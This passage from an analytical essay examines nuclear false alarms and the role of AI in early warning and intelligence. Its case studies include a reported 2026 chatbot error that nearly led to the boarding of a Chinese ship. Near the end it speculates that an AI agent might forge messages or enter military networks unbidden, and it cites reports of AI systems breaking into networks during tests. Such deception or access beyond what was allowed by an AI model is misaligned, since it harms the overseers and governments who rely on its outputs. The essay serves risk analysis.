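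The radar was working properly, but the signal was ambiguous. Norway's foreign ministry had written to Russia and other neighbours on 21 December with information that would have resolved it, giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. The letter was somewhere in Moscow or still in the post, and apparently never reached the radar operators.

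President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which links a Russian president to the military command, for the first time. A former CIA official later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compares such assessments with Russian ones, which are mostly much calmer. Officers at the radar said they quickly worked out that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believed the alert had reached Yeltsin's briefcase but reportedly not the crews who launch missiles. Pavel Podvig, one of the three physicists who studied the 1983 alarm, doubts that it reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He rated the incident's danger 3 out of 10 and said that Russia's standard procedure is to wait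 for nuclear explosions on its territory.

Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak, and a story about the briefcase reminded the West that Russia still had nuclear weapons. The dramatic version comes largely from Yeltsin himself, so Podvig's reading seems better.

### How much one alert should count

Officers in all four cases had to judge how likely an attack was, given an alert. That probability depends on the sensor's quality and on how likely an attack was before the alert, which statisticians call the base rate or prior.

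Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day in peacetime is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over ten million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 10,100 alerts would be real, so the chance that any one alert means an attack is about 1 per cent.

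A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors give an alert, the chance of an attack is 98 in 108, or about 91 per cent. If every fault in the first sensor also affects the second, the second confirms all 10,000 false alarms and the chance of an attack stays at 1 per cent.

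Real systems would fall somewhere in between, and they don't have to share many faults to lose most of the benefit.

| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Calm, one alert | 1% |
| Calm, two alerts, no shared faults | 91% |
| Calm, two alerts, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 47% |
| Calm, two alerts, 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 9% |
| Calm, two alerts, all false alarms shared | 1% |
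| Crisis, one alert | 91% |
| Crisis, one alert, second sensor silent | 9% |

The crisis rows assume a prior of 1 in 100. The sensor is no worse than before, but attacks are now common enough among the ten million days that 99,000 of 108,900 alerts would be real. One alert in a crisis therefore makes an attack about as probable as two independent alerts do in peacetime. That probability would exceed both the 20 and 50 per cent thresholds at which striking looks better than waiting in the earlier model.

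These inputs are invented, and the weakest is the prior, the daily chance of nuclear war, because nobody can measure it. If leaders in a crisis believe it is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will think an alert is 91 per cent likely to be real when the correct figure is 9 per cent. Real warning systems may also be less reliable than the assumed sensor. NORAD held four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about one every 137 days.

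Still, the arithmetic explains much of what happened. In June 1980 the direct feeds showed no missiles, which was strong evidence against an attack, and the prior probability of one was low. Petrov's prior was higher because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

### What machine learning could get wrong

In 1980, software already processed sensor data before it reached officers, comparing each infrared flash with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles. With machine learning, engineers give a program many examples instead of writing every rule themselves, and the program adjusts itself until it sorts the examples correctly. The resulting model may pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought of. If the model is a neural network, it is also hard to explain why it reached a particular answer, as Messmer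 notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). An officer with a few minutes to challenge that answer might have no reasoning to check.

A model can learn to detect a launch from real data on missile tests and space launches, but it has no real data on a nuclear missile attack because no country has recorded one. Developers could train it on simulated attacks, but then it would learn what the simulation's designers expect an attack to look like. In November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered the live warning system, and a model trained on similar simulations would probably have classified them as a real attack.

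A model can also be used in conditions missing from its training. Messmer's main concern is that peacetime data differ from data in a crisis, when both sides move forces, disperse submarines and perhaps jam each other. The error rate engineers measured in peacetime would then no longer apply. Suppose a model gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 during trials. In a crisis where the prior probability of attack is 1 in 100, officers who trusted that rate would be 99 per cent certain that an alert was real. If crisis conditions had raised the false-alarm rate to one day in 100, the correct probability would be 50 per cent.

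The model's scores also might not show that an input was unfamiliar. A program trained to sort flashes into "missile", "fire" and "sunlight" has to divide its confidence among those three, even when the flash is something else. Some models give very high scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Petrov's console had a crude version of this problem when it gave its top grade to a reflection. He knew enough about the machine to distrust the grade, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, makes it harder to count on operators doing the same.

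Based on the table, shared software appears to be the greatest danger. If one model reads both the satellite and the radar data, or two models learned from the same examples, both channels may be wrong at the same time. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether the United States should require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, to match its rule about two kinds of sensor. This would help against a bug or a corrupted dataset, but less against gaps that every dataset has, such as the lack of data from real attacks.

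Making warning systems consistent can also make their errors harder to detect. Bowsher complained in 1985 that computers at NORAD and the other command posts could reach different assessments from the same data, and the Air Force was working to remove the differences. That was sensible, since commanders do not want to dispute calculations during an attack. But in June 1980, disagreement between screens was one of the clues that revealed the fault. A single model that sent every command post the same wrong answer would remove that clue.

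The wording of a model's output can also affect how an analyst responds. Depp and Scharre imagine a model that detects the fuelling of a missile. An analyst who sees the event labelled "fueling" may look for more information, whereas the label "preparing to launch" gives the analyst a conclusion that the data may not support.

### The case for using it anyway

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds that most published work on the subject is negative. It bases this on several hundred results from one chatbot search, which is a rough method, but the impression is probably right. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that many of the same experts also expect benefits from better warning. Depp and Scharre, for example, think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving the detection of attacks, provided that people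 keep making the judgements that depend on context.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the optimists' argument that software might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, instead of trading one for the other, because it can process far more data in a few minutes than people can. The paper's own experiments concern nuclear threats rather than attack warning.

Fewer false alarms would calm governments. If the false alarm rate fell from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the average time between false alarms would grow from under three years to about 27. Missing fewer attacks would also help, because the lack of an alert would be stronger evidence that there is no attack. In the crisis example, the chance of attack is 9 per cent when one sensor gives an alert and the other doesn't. If the silent sensor detected 99.9 per cent of attacks instead of 99, that chance would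 drop to 1 per cent.

Some tools for reducing false warnings already exist or are close to being ready. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures, or check sensor readings for odd patterns that indicate a broken sensor.

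Of the four alarms, tools like these would have had the best chance of preventing the one in 1983. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of recorded natural phenomena to help it design later systems, and such records are excellent training data for a model that filters out reflections. In 1995 a program that matched radar tracks to announced launches would have identified the rocket in seconds, but only if someone had entered Norway's letter. A fault detector might have caught the random 2s of June 1980, although NORAD solved that problem with ordinary software that compared outgoing messages with incoming data. The November 1979 data would have been the hardest to catch because they were meant to look like an attack.

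Software that speeds up the assessment of a warning could also give the president more time to decide. In the earlier estimate, officers and the president had about 13 minutes to assess an attack from Russian territory and decide how to respond. If software cut three minutes from the assessment, the president could use them to ask questions or wait for the radars. Messmer thinks this extra time could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. It would do so only if governments used it to deliberate, and a military that gets its assessments faster may start to expect faster decisions.

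On balance, the narrow tools look worth having. A program that rules out a reflection or flags a broken sensor removes a reason for alarm, and officers can check its work. The argument is much weaker for a program that assesses all the evidence and reports an attack, because it would need contextual judgement and training data that nobody has.

### What is in use

According to Agahi, current American warning systems are semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting them. The equipment is changing. In *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, Albon (2026) reported in October that the Space Force had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, whose design dates from the 1970s, as it prepared to field a new warning network.

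Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported in September that the Pentagon was seeking AI systems to reduce confusion in missile defence. Agahi describes the aim as combining satellite, radar and other intelligence data and finding connections that analysts might miss. Senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. These are missile defence projects, and none is an AI that warns the president of nuclear attack. But missile defence and nuclear warning use some of the same sensors, and combining many feeds in one program can make once-independent checks depend on that program without anyone noticing.

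In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp revisited their earlier article and judged that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. The nuclear use they mentioned was cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

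Since 2022, American policy has required human involvement in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to cover warning. But Depp and Scharre observed that the policy doesn't specify whether an officer can satisfy it by passing on a model's conclusion, or whether someone has to examine the underlying data.

Much less is public about Russia and China, and no good public evidence shows how much machine learning either uses to interpret warnings. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could honour that commitment while using a model to determine whether sensors had detected a missile. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that China and the United States could make a further agreement on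 human involvement in early warning, since neither wants a war by mistake.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for a new generation of these reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as intended, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. The organisation argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions.

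Reviewers could still trace each warning from the sensor to the president's briefing and mark every place where two supposedly separate channels share a computer, model or training data. They could corrupt one channel on purpose and see whether the other also goes wrong. They could test a new model on the clouds of 1983 or the rocket of 1995, along with stranger cases its developers have never seen, and record the confidence it assigns to its wrong answers. They could give duty officers false outputs in exercises and time how quickly the officers object.

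All of this has to happen on separate equipment. The alarm of November 1979 began with a test on live computers, and the alarm of 6 June 1980 began with an attempt to diagnose the previous alarm.

Reviewers cannot confirm a very low false-alarm rate by observing a system, because it would take too long. If a system runs for n days without a false alarm, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that the true daily rate is below about 3/n. Showing that one sensor gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 1,000 would take 3,000 days without one, or a little over eight years. Showing that two sensors give a false alarm together on fewer than one day in a million would take about 8,200 years. Replaying recorded data is quicker, but it tests only the conditions in the recordings. Whenever engineers retrain the model, some of the evidence about the old version no longer applies.

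## Mistaken reports and deliberate fakes made with AI

Governments learn what their rivals are doing from sensors and also from intelligence reports, which people write and can get wrong. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board it. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

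### From a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account in enough detail for readers to follow the error from start to finish.

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The analyst entered it into a chatbot. The system combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases, and produced a wrong answer about the cargo.
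3. The analyst did not notice, and used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report.
4. The report went round the military, and commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that it came from a chatbot and that the chatbot was wrong, and called the operation off.

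The ship carried on with its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The chatbot mixed public information with secret intercepts, so a reader could not easily tell which supported the claim about weapons parts. The official format hid the chatbot's role, and commanders are used to relying on documents in that format.

The operation stopped because somebody asked how the analyst had reached the conclusion. No public account explains why they asked so late, or why they asked at all. If such a review is routine before any boarding, the safeguards worked, though with little time to spare, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the United States was lucky. In June 1980, officers who saw false missiles on their screens could check them within minutes against direct feeds from satellites and radars. Officers can't check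 a ship's cargo this way, because satellites can't see into its hold.

This account rests entirely on sources CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passages that attribute each claim. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, also notes the uncertainty about the chatbot.

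The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Neither Washington nor Beijing had commented officially by 21 September, according to World Socialist Web Site's *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026), a fiercely partisan account. Three US senators cited the incident in a letter that month, but they relied on public reports, so the letter does not independently confirm it. Four sources agree on the outline, so it is credible that a chatbot's error nearly led to a boarding, but the claim that it nearly led to a war is one person's opinion.

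The United States had a false reason for a conventional operation against a nuclear-armed state, but it was neither alarmed nor desperate, and nobody involved thought a nuclear attack was coming. As far as anyone has shown, China was not taking the hostile action American commanders believed it was taking. But if the boarding had gone ahead, it would have been a real hostile act against China.

One precedent suggests a calmer outcome. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. That intelligence error did not involve AI. China also agreed to the search, and its navy was much weaker then, whereas the 2026 plan was for armed Americans to board without asking. The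 Maritime Executive judged that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which seems a safer conclusion than the anonymous source's talk of war.

Such an incident would create a nuclear danger only later, if at all. In the earlier example of warning sensors, a single alert indicated a 1 per cent chance of an attack on a calm day and a 91 per cent chance in a crisis. An armed confrontation at sea would bring both governments closer to the crisis case. A chatbot's error about cargo could therefore help to make a false radar warning of missiles believable.

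### Why a language model answers when it does not know

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. The training rewards plausible continuations, so a model asked about something it never learned can still produce a fluent, specific answer that has no basis, which researchers call hallucination. The wording may not reveal the problem.

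Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave two reasons why models make things up in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The first is that many facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model right after training on that text will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

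The other reason is the way developers test and improve models afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance scores zero, so a model trained to score well will guess. Suppose a wrong answer instead lost nine points. A model with probability *p* of being right would then score *p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 9, on average by answering, which is better than zero only when *p* is above 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to impose penalties like this and to tell the model what they are.

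The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures the problem with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of times a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, when it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October the firm had found rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

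The table below converts these rates into something an analyst would notice, assuming for illustration that every model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 3% |

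A model with a high rate can still know a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy on the same test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An analyst who repeatedly found it right on familiar subjects would have good reason to trust it, and could be badly misled on an obscure one. The firm's overall ranking of models also gives some support to Kalai's point about incentives, since accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination for 5.

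These rates do not measure the chance that an intelligence report is wrong. The questions are hard, and in October Artificial Analysis removed those that models had largely mastered. They also test recall, whereas the analyst's chatbot had documents to work from. It may have misread the manifest or drawn an inference that the intercepts did not support. A model given the right documents is less likely to invent facts, but it can still make either mistake.

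### How many more reports like this one

CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. According to The Maritime Executive, the sources also said the American armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and choosing targets. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy aims to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

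With that many users, even rare errors will happen regularly. Suppose one in a thousand of those people writes one AI-assisted intelligence report a week, for a total of 156,000 a year. If one report in a thousand contains a mistake serious enough to set off an operation, there will be 156 such mistakes a year. Reviewers who caught 99 per cent of them would still miss one or two a year, though most commanders would probably consider that a good review. These rates are invented, and most of the operations would not involve a nuclear-armed state.

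The senators who wrote in September were Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on intelligence, the armed services and defence spending. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and a strike at Minab in Iran, where an AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated geographical data. If the reports are right, the Minab error, unlike the one in the ship incident, came from old data. A model that never hallucinated would not have prevented it, because a system can reason correctly from an old map and still pick the wrong building.

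The letter called for standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence, especially where it might prompt action "against a nuclear-armed adversary". No standard could achieve that, since intelligence written entirely by people contains errors too. A more realistic rule would require analysts to mark the passages a model drafted and attach the source document for each important claim. Someone could then have compared the sentence about weapons parts with the manifest before any aircraft took off. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI researcher quoted by Feng, recommends the older practice of checking information against several sources.

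Some officers had urged caution before the story became public. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 2026) names Admiral Frank Bradley among them. Bradley heads Special Operations Command, where the analyst worked.

### Automation bias

The analyst's failure to question the chatbot looks like automation bias, in which a person either acts on a machine's wrong output or overlooks a real problem because the machine did not flag it.

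For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft in pictures. The participants then got advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

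People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little were the most inclined to defer to it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate how much they know. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and the source of the advice also affected whether they changed their minds.

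The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake and no superior to answer to, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a command post. The shape of the curve is more worrying, because a programme that gives chatbots to three million people will, at least for a while, create many users who know a little about AI.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a set of case studies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The case study attributes much of the difference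 between the two systems to organisation. The Army had taught its crews to rely on Patriot's automatic functions, while the Navy kept people more actively involved in Aegis.

People who are actively involved in a decision can also make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. The crew would have done better to trust the computers, so telling officers to be sceptical of AI is not much use unless they also have a way to find out when it is wrong.

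Automation bias explains the analyst's mistake better than the commanders', because the commanders did not know that a machine was involved. They trusted a colleague and a familiar form of document, as militaries train people to do. Training them to distrust chatbots would not have helped, but a label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have.

### Starting somebody else's war

The analyst meant to inform the military, but someone else might give a nuclear-armed government a false report to deceive it. Strategists were already discussing the extreme result, catalytic war, in the late 1950s. The Australian political scientist Arthur Lee Burns analysed it in *The Rationale of Catalytic War* (1959). In 1960 the RAND strategist Herman Kahn listed it among the ways a nuclear war might begin, alongside accident, miscalculation and deliberate choice.

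Herman Kahn thought the third party might be desperate. He imagined India losing a war to China and concluding that its best hope was to get the United States to attack China and the Soviet Union. Desperation can therefore lead a state to try to deceive others as well as to strike first.

In the classic version, the third party explodes a nuclear weapon of its own so that one superpower blames the other. Many analysts considered this far-fetched, largely because few groups could get such a weapon. The Modern War Institute argues that digital technology removes this obstacle, because a convincing lie about an attack might provoke the same response as a real explosion.

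The closest real example is a false news story from December 2016, which did not involve AI and probably took little planning. A website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was "a Nuclear state too". The Israeli defence ministry replied on Twitter that the threat was fictitious. The article had attributed it to Moshe Yaalon, who had left office as defence minister seven months earlier, so a quick check would have exposed the story.

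It is alarming that a minister with responsibilities for a nuclear arsenal did not take that minute. But nothing suggests that Pakistan raised the readiness of its forces or that Asif expected an attack. Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis with each other, and a public denial settled the matter. The case is good evidence that a crude fake can draw a nuclear threat from a senior official, but not that such a fake can start a war.

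The Modern War Institute has imagined how better fakes might do more harm. In one scenario, someone floods social media with false satellite images of a state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The state's rival cannot tell whether the images are real, comes under pressure from its own military and attacks first. In another, hackers make a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of real people) of one state's commanders plotting a surprise attack, and leak it into the AI systems that gather intelligence for the supposed target. The institute does not treat either outcome as inevitable, because analysts might expose the fake or the accused state might offer reassurance through a private channel.

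It also cites research showing that existing beliefs matter more than gullibility in whether people believe fakes, so a fake can gain acceptance even when it is easy to debunk. In a crisis, when each government already expects the worst of the other, even an imperfect fake video could be convincing if it matched those expectations.

Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations made a related argument in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, December 2025). Governments have concentrated on keeping AI away from the decision to launch. Dumbacher worries that a person could retain that decision but base it on fabricated or AI-distorted information, in which case human control would not help much. The ship incident a few months later fits this argument quite well, although the error was unintentional and the operation was conventional.

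In the March 2026 issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which is about disinformation, the analyst Herb Lin describes three hypothetical routes to nuclear escalation, in which AI shapes what leaders perceive, contaminates their intelligence and garbles the signals that nuclear states send each other. Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, quotes him as saying that AI can raise the risk by "overloading analysts" and "compressing decision timelines", among other things. Even poor fakes are dangerous when they overload analysts, because checking them all takes time that a crisis may not allow.

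The issue also includes Polina Sinovets's article on Russia's claims in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to explode a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. Drollette summarises Sinovets's argument that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and so to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river. On this reading, Russia was itself the forger and was not mistaken about Ukraine, so it was neither alarmed nor the victim of a catalytic plot.

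Checks discredited the claims. One of the photographs that Russia's foreign ministry offered as evidence showed smoke detectors in Slovenia in 2010. At Ukraine's request, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites Russia had named and found no sign of a dirty bomb, but this took more than a week.

### How much a video should count

Better deepfakes may not make leaders steadily easier to fool. Suppose that, in a crisis, a government thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its rival is planning to attack within the week. A video appears of the rival's generals discussing such a plan. If the plan is real, the chance of such a video leaking is 1 in 100. If there is no plan, the chance that somebody will forge one is 1 in 1,000. The video is then ten times as likely to appear if the plan is real, and the probability of an attack rises from 0.1 per cent to about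 1 per cent.

Now suppose fakes become so easy to make that the chance of a fake is also 1 in 100. The video is then equally likely to appear either way, so the probability should stay at 0.1 per cent. The easier it is to make fakes, the weaker any video is as evidence, and a government that understands this will mostly ignore such videos.

The most dangerous period may therefore come after forgeries have improved but before leaders have adjusted. Once leaders adjust, genuine recordings also lose value as evidence, including those a government might release to show that its forces are standing down. The calculation also applies only if the government considers the chance of forgery at all. If an AI system has summarised the video in a sentence for the morning briefing, senior leaders may not realise that the information came from a video that could be forged.

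### Could an AI system be the third party?

So far people have used AI to make the false report. More speculatively, an AI system might deceive two states without anyone telling it to.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined a more extreme version, asking whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, an engineered disease or the deliberate alteration of the climate. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep going once people were gone. Even using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. They could not rule out extinction by the other two routes.

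That is a useful corrective to the claim in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) that the ship incident could have led to human extinction. But the study's threshold of extinction is very high, and a nuclear war that left most of humanity alive would still be among the worst events in history. Starting such a war would also be easier than causing extinction. A catalytic AI system would need access to information that leaders rely on and the ability to deceive them. It would not need to control any missiles, since frightened governments would launch their own, or to survive afterwards.

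An AI agent might cause a war without aiming to. While pursuing some ordinary goal, it could forge a message or enter a military network because doing so helped, much as an employee might lie to close a sale without wishing to harm the country. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. These cases show that AI systems can break into networks nobody sent them into, but no public case shows one deceiving a government.

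Biddle argues that such fears distract from a nearer danger. A language model's error almost led the United States into a confrontation with China while an analyst was directly supervising the model. Biddle is right on present evidence, because thousands of people in the military already pass on chatbots' answers, while an AI system that sets two nuclear states against each other remains hypothetical. The two dangers overlap, though, because the habits that let an error through in 2026 would also let a deception through.

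If an AI system deceived a state in this way, no adversary would have acted. The state might find that very hard to believe, especially if the system came from a company in the rival's country.

### Checking with sensors and hotlines

Nuclear-armed states can check claims from chatbots and videos against their own satellites, radars and spies, and they can telephone each other. How much this helps depends on what the false report is about. The times in this table are rough guesses.

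| False report | Independent check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles are in the air | Satellites and radars | Minutes |
| Mobile launchers have left their bases | Satellite images, intercepts | Hours, or longer |
| A ship is carrying weapons parts | Inspection | Days |
| Enemy generals have decided to attack | Intercepts or a well-placed spy | Unknown |

Sensors built to detect missile launches would probably expose a fake video of one, unless the sensors were faulty, so a deepfake alone is unlikely to cause a nuclear launch within minutes. Fakes about intentions are harder to disprove, because no sensor can detect a decision that has not yet been acted on. Most states also have far fewer sensors than the United States. In 2016, for example, Pakistan could not have watched Israel's missile bases continuously from space.

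The most reliable check was to inspect the ship's cargo, but boarding the ship was the dangerous act. The United States could have asked for an inspection at the next port, as it did with the Yinhe. That would have taken longer, but nothing public suggests that the United States had to stop the shipment that day.

The other possible check is a hotline, a dedicated link between two governments. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. It carried text from the start, because the two governments thought leaders were more likely to misunderstand each other in a spoken conversation. Sending text over an authenticated link now has the unexpected benefit of giving forgers no voice to imitate. Informal channels are much more vulnerable to this kind of forgery. In 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Secretary of State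 Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers over the messaging app Signal.

Hotlines also have older weaknesses. The other side may not answer, or may not call. China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Pakistani officials said India did not use its military hotline after the accidental missile launch of 2022. Officials can also use direct calls to spread a story, as Russia's defence minister did in October 2022 when he telephoned several Western counterparts with the dirty bomb story.

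The second weakness is that a denial proves very little, because a government planning an attack would deny it too. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is about to strike. An innocent rival would deny it 99 per cent of the time and a guilty one 95 per cent. A denial therefore lowers the probability only to 29 per cent. To be believed, an innocent rival has to do something a guilty one would avoid. If an innocent rival would let inspectors in 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 10 per cent, an invitation to inspect lowers the probability to 5 per cent.

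China and the United States have begun to set up a channel for reporting errors made by AI. The World Socialist Web Site reports that on 20 September 2026, two days after CNN's story, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue on AI that would include a system for notifying each other of incidents. Axios reported that the United States announced such a channel after the two presidents met later that month. Shen Yi of Fudan University, quoted by Feng, argues that such cooperation would not require either side to share its algorithms or military models.

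The channel would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead. American officials could have told Beijing quickly that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and that no wider operation against Chinese shipping was under way. Beijing might not have believed them, since a government that had seized the ship for other reasons could have offered the same excuse. Releasing the ship at once and showing Chinese officials how the report came about would have been more convincing, but it would have meant disclosing some of the secret intercepts used in the report.

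## Cyber intrusions and system faults that look like the start of an attack

A government can check a doubtful report against its own sensors only while it can communicate with them. On the night of 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Officers tried to call NORAD in Colorado, but that line was dead too.

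### Silence on the line

The officers in Nebraska had good reason to suspect an attack. Thule would have been among the first targets of a Soviet strike, and SAC believed that its lines took separate routes, so an accident seemed very unlikely to cut them all. SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft. Then a B-52 crew on patrol near Thule contacted the base and confirmed that it was still there. The cause was an overheated motor at a telephone relay station in Colorado that all the supposedly separate lines ran through.

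An example with invented numbers shows how much the belief in separate lines mattered. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and an attack would cut both lines half the time. If officers think both lines fail by accident on one night in a million, they would estimate from the silence that an attack is 83 per cent likely. If both lines actually go dead whenever a single relay fails, and it fails on one night in 1,000, the correct figure is 0.5 per cent.

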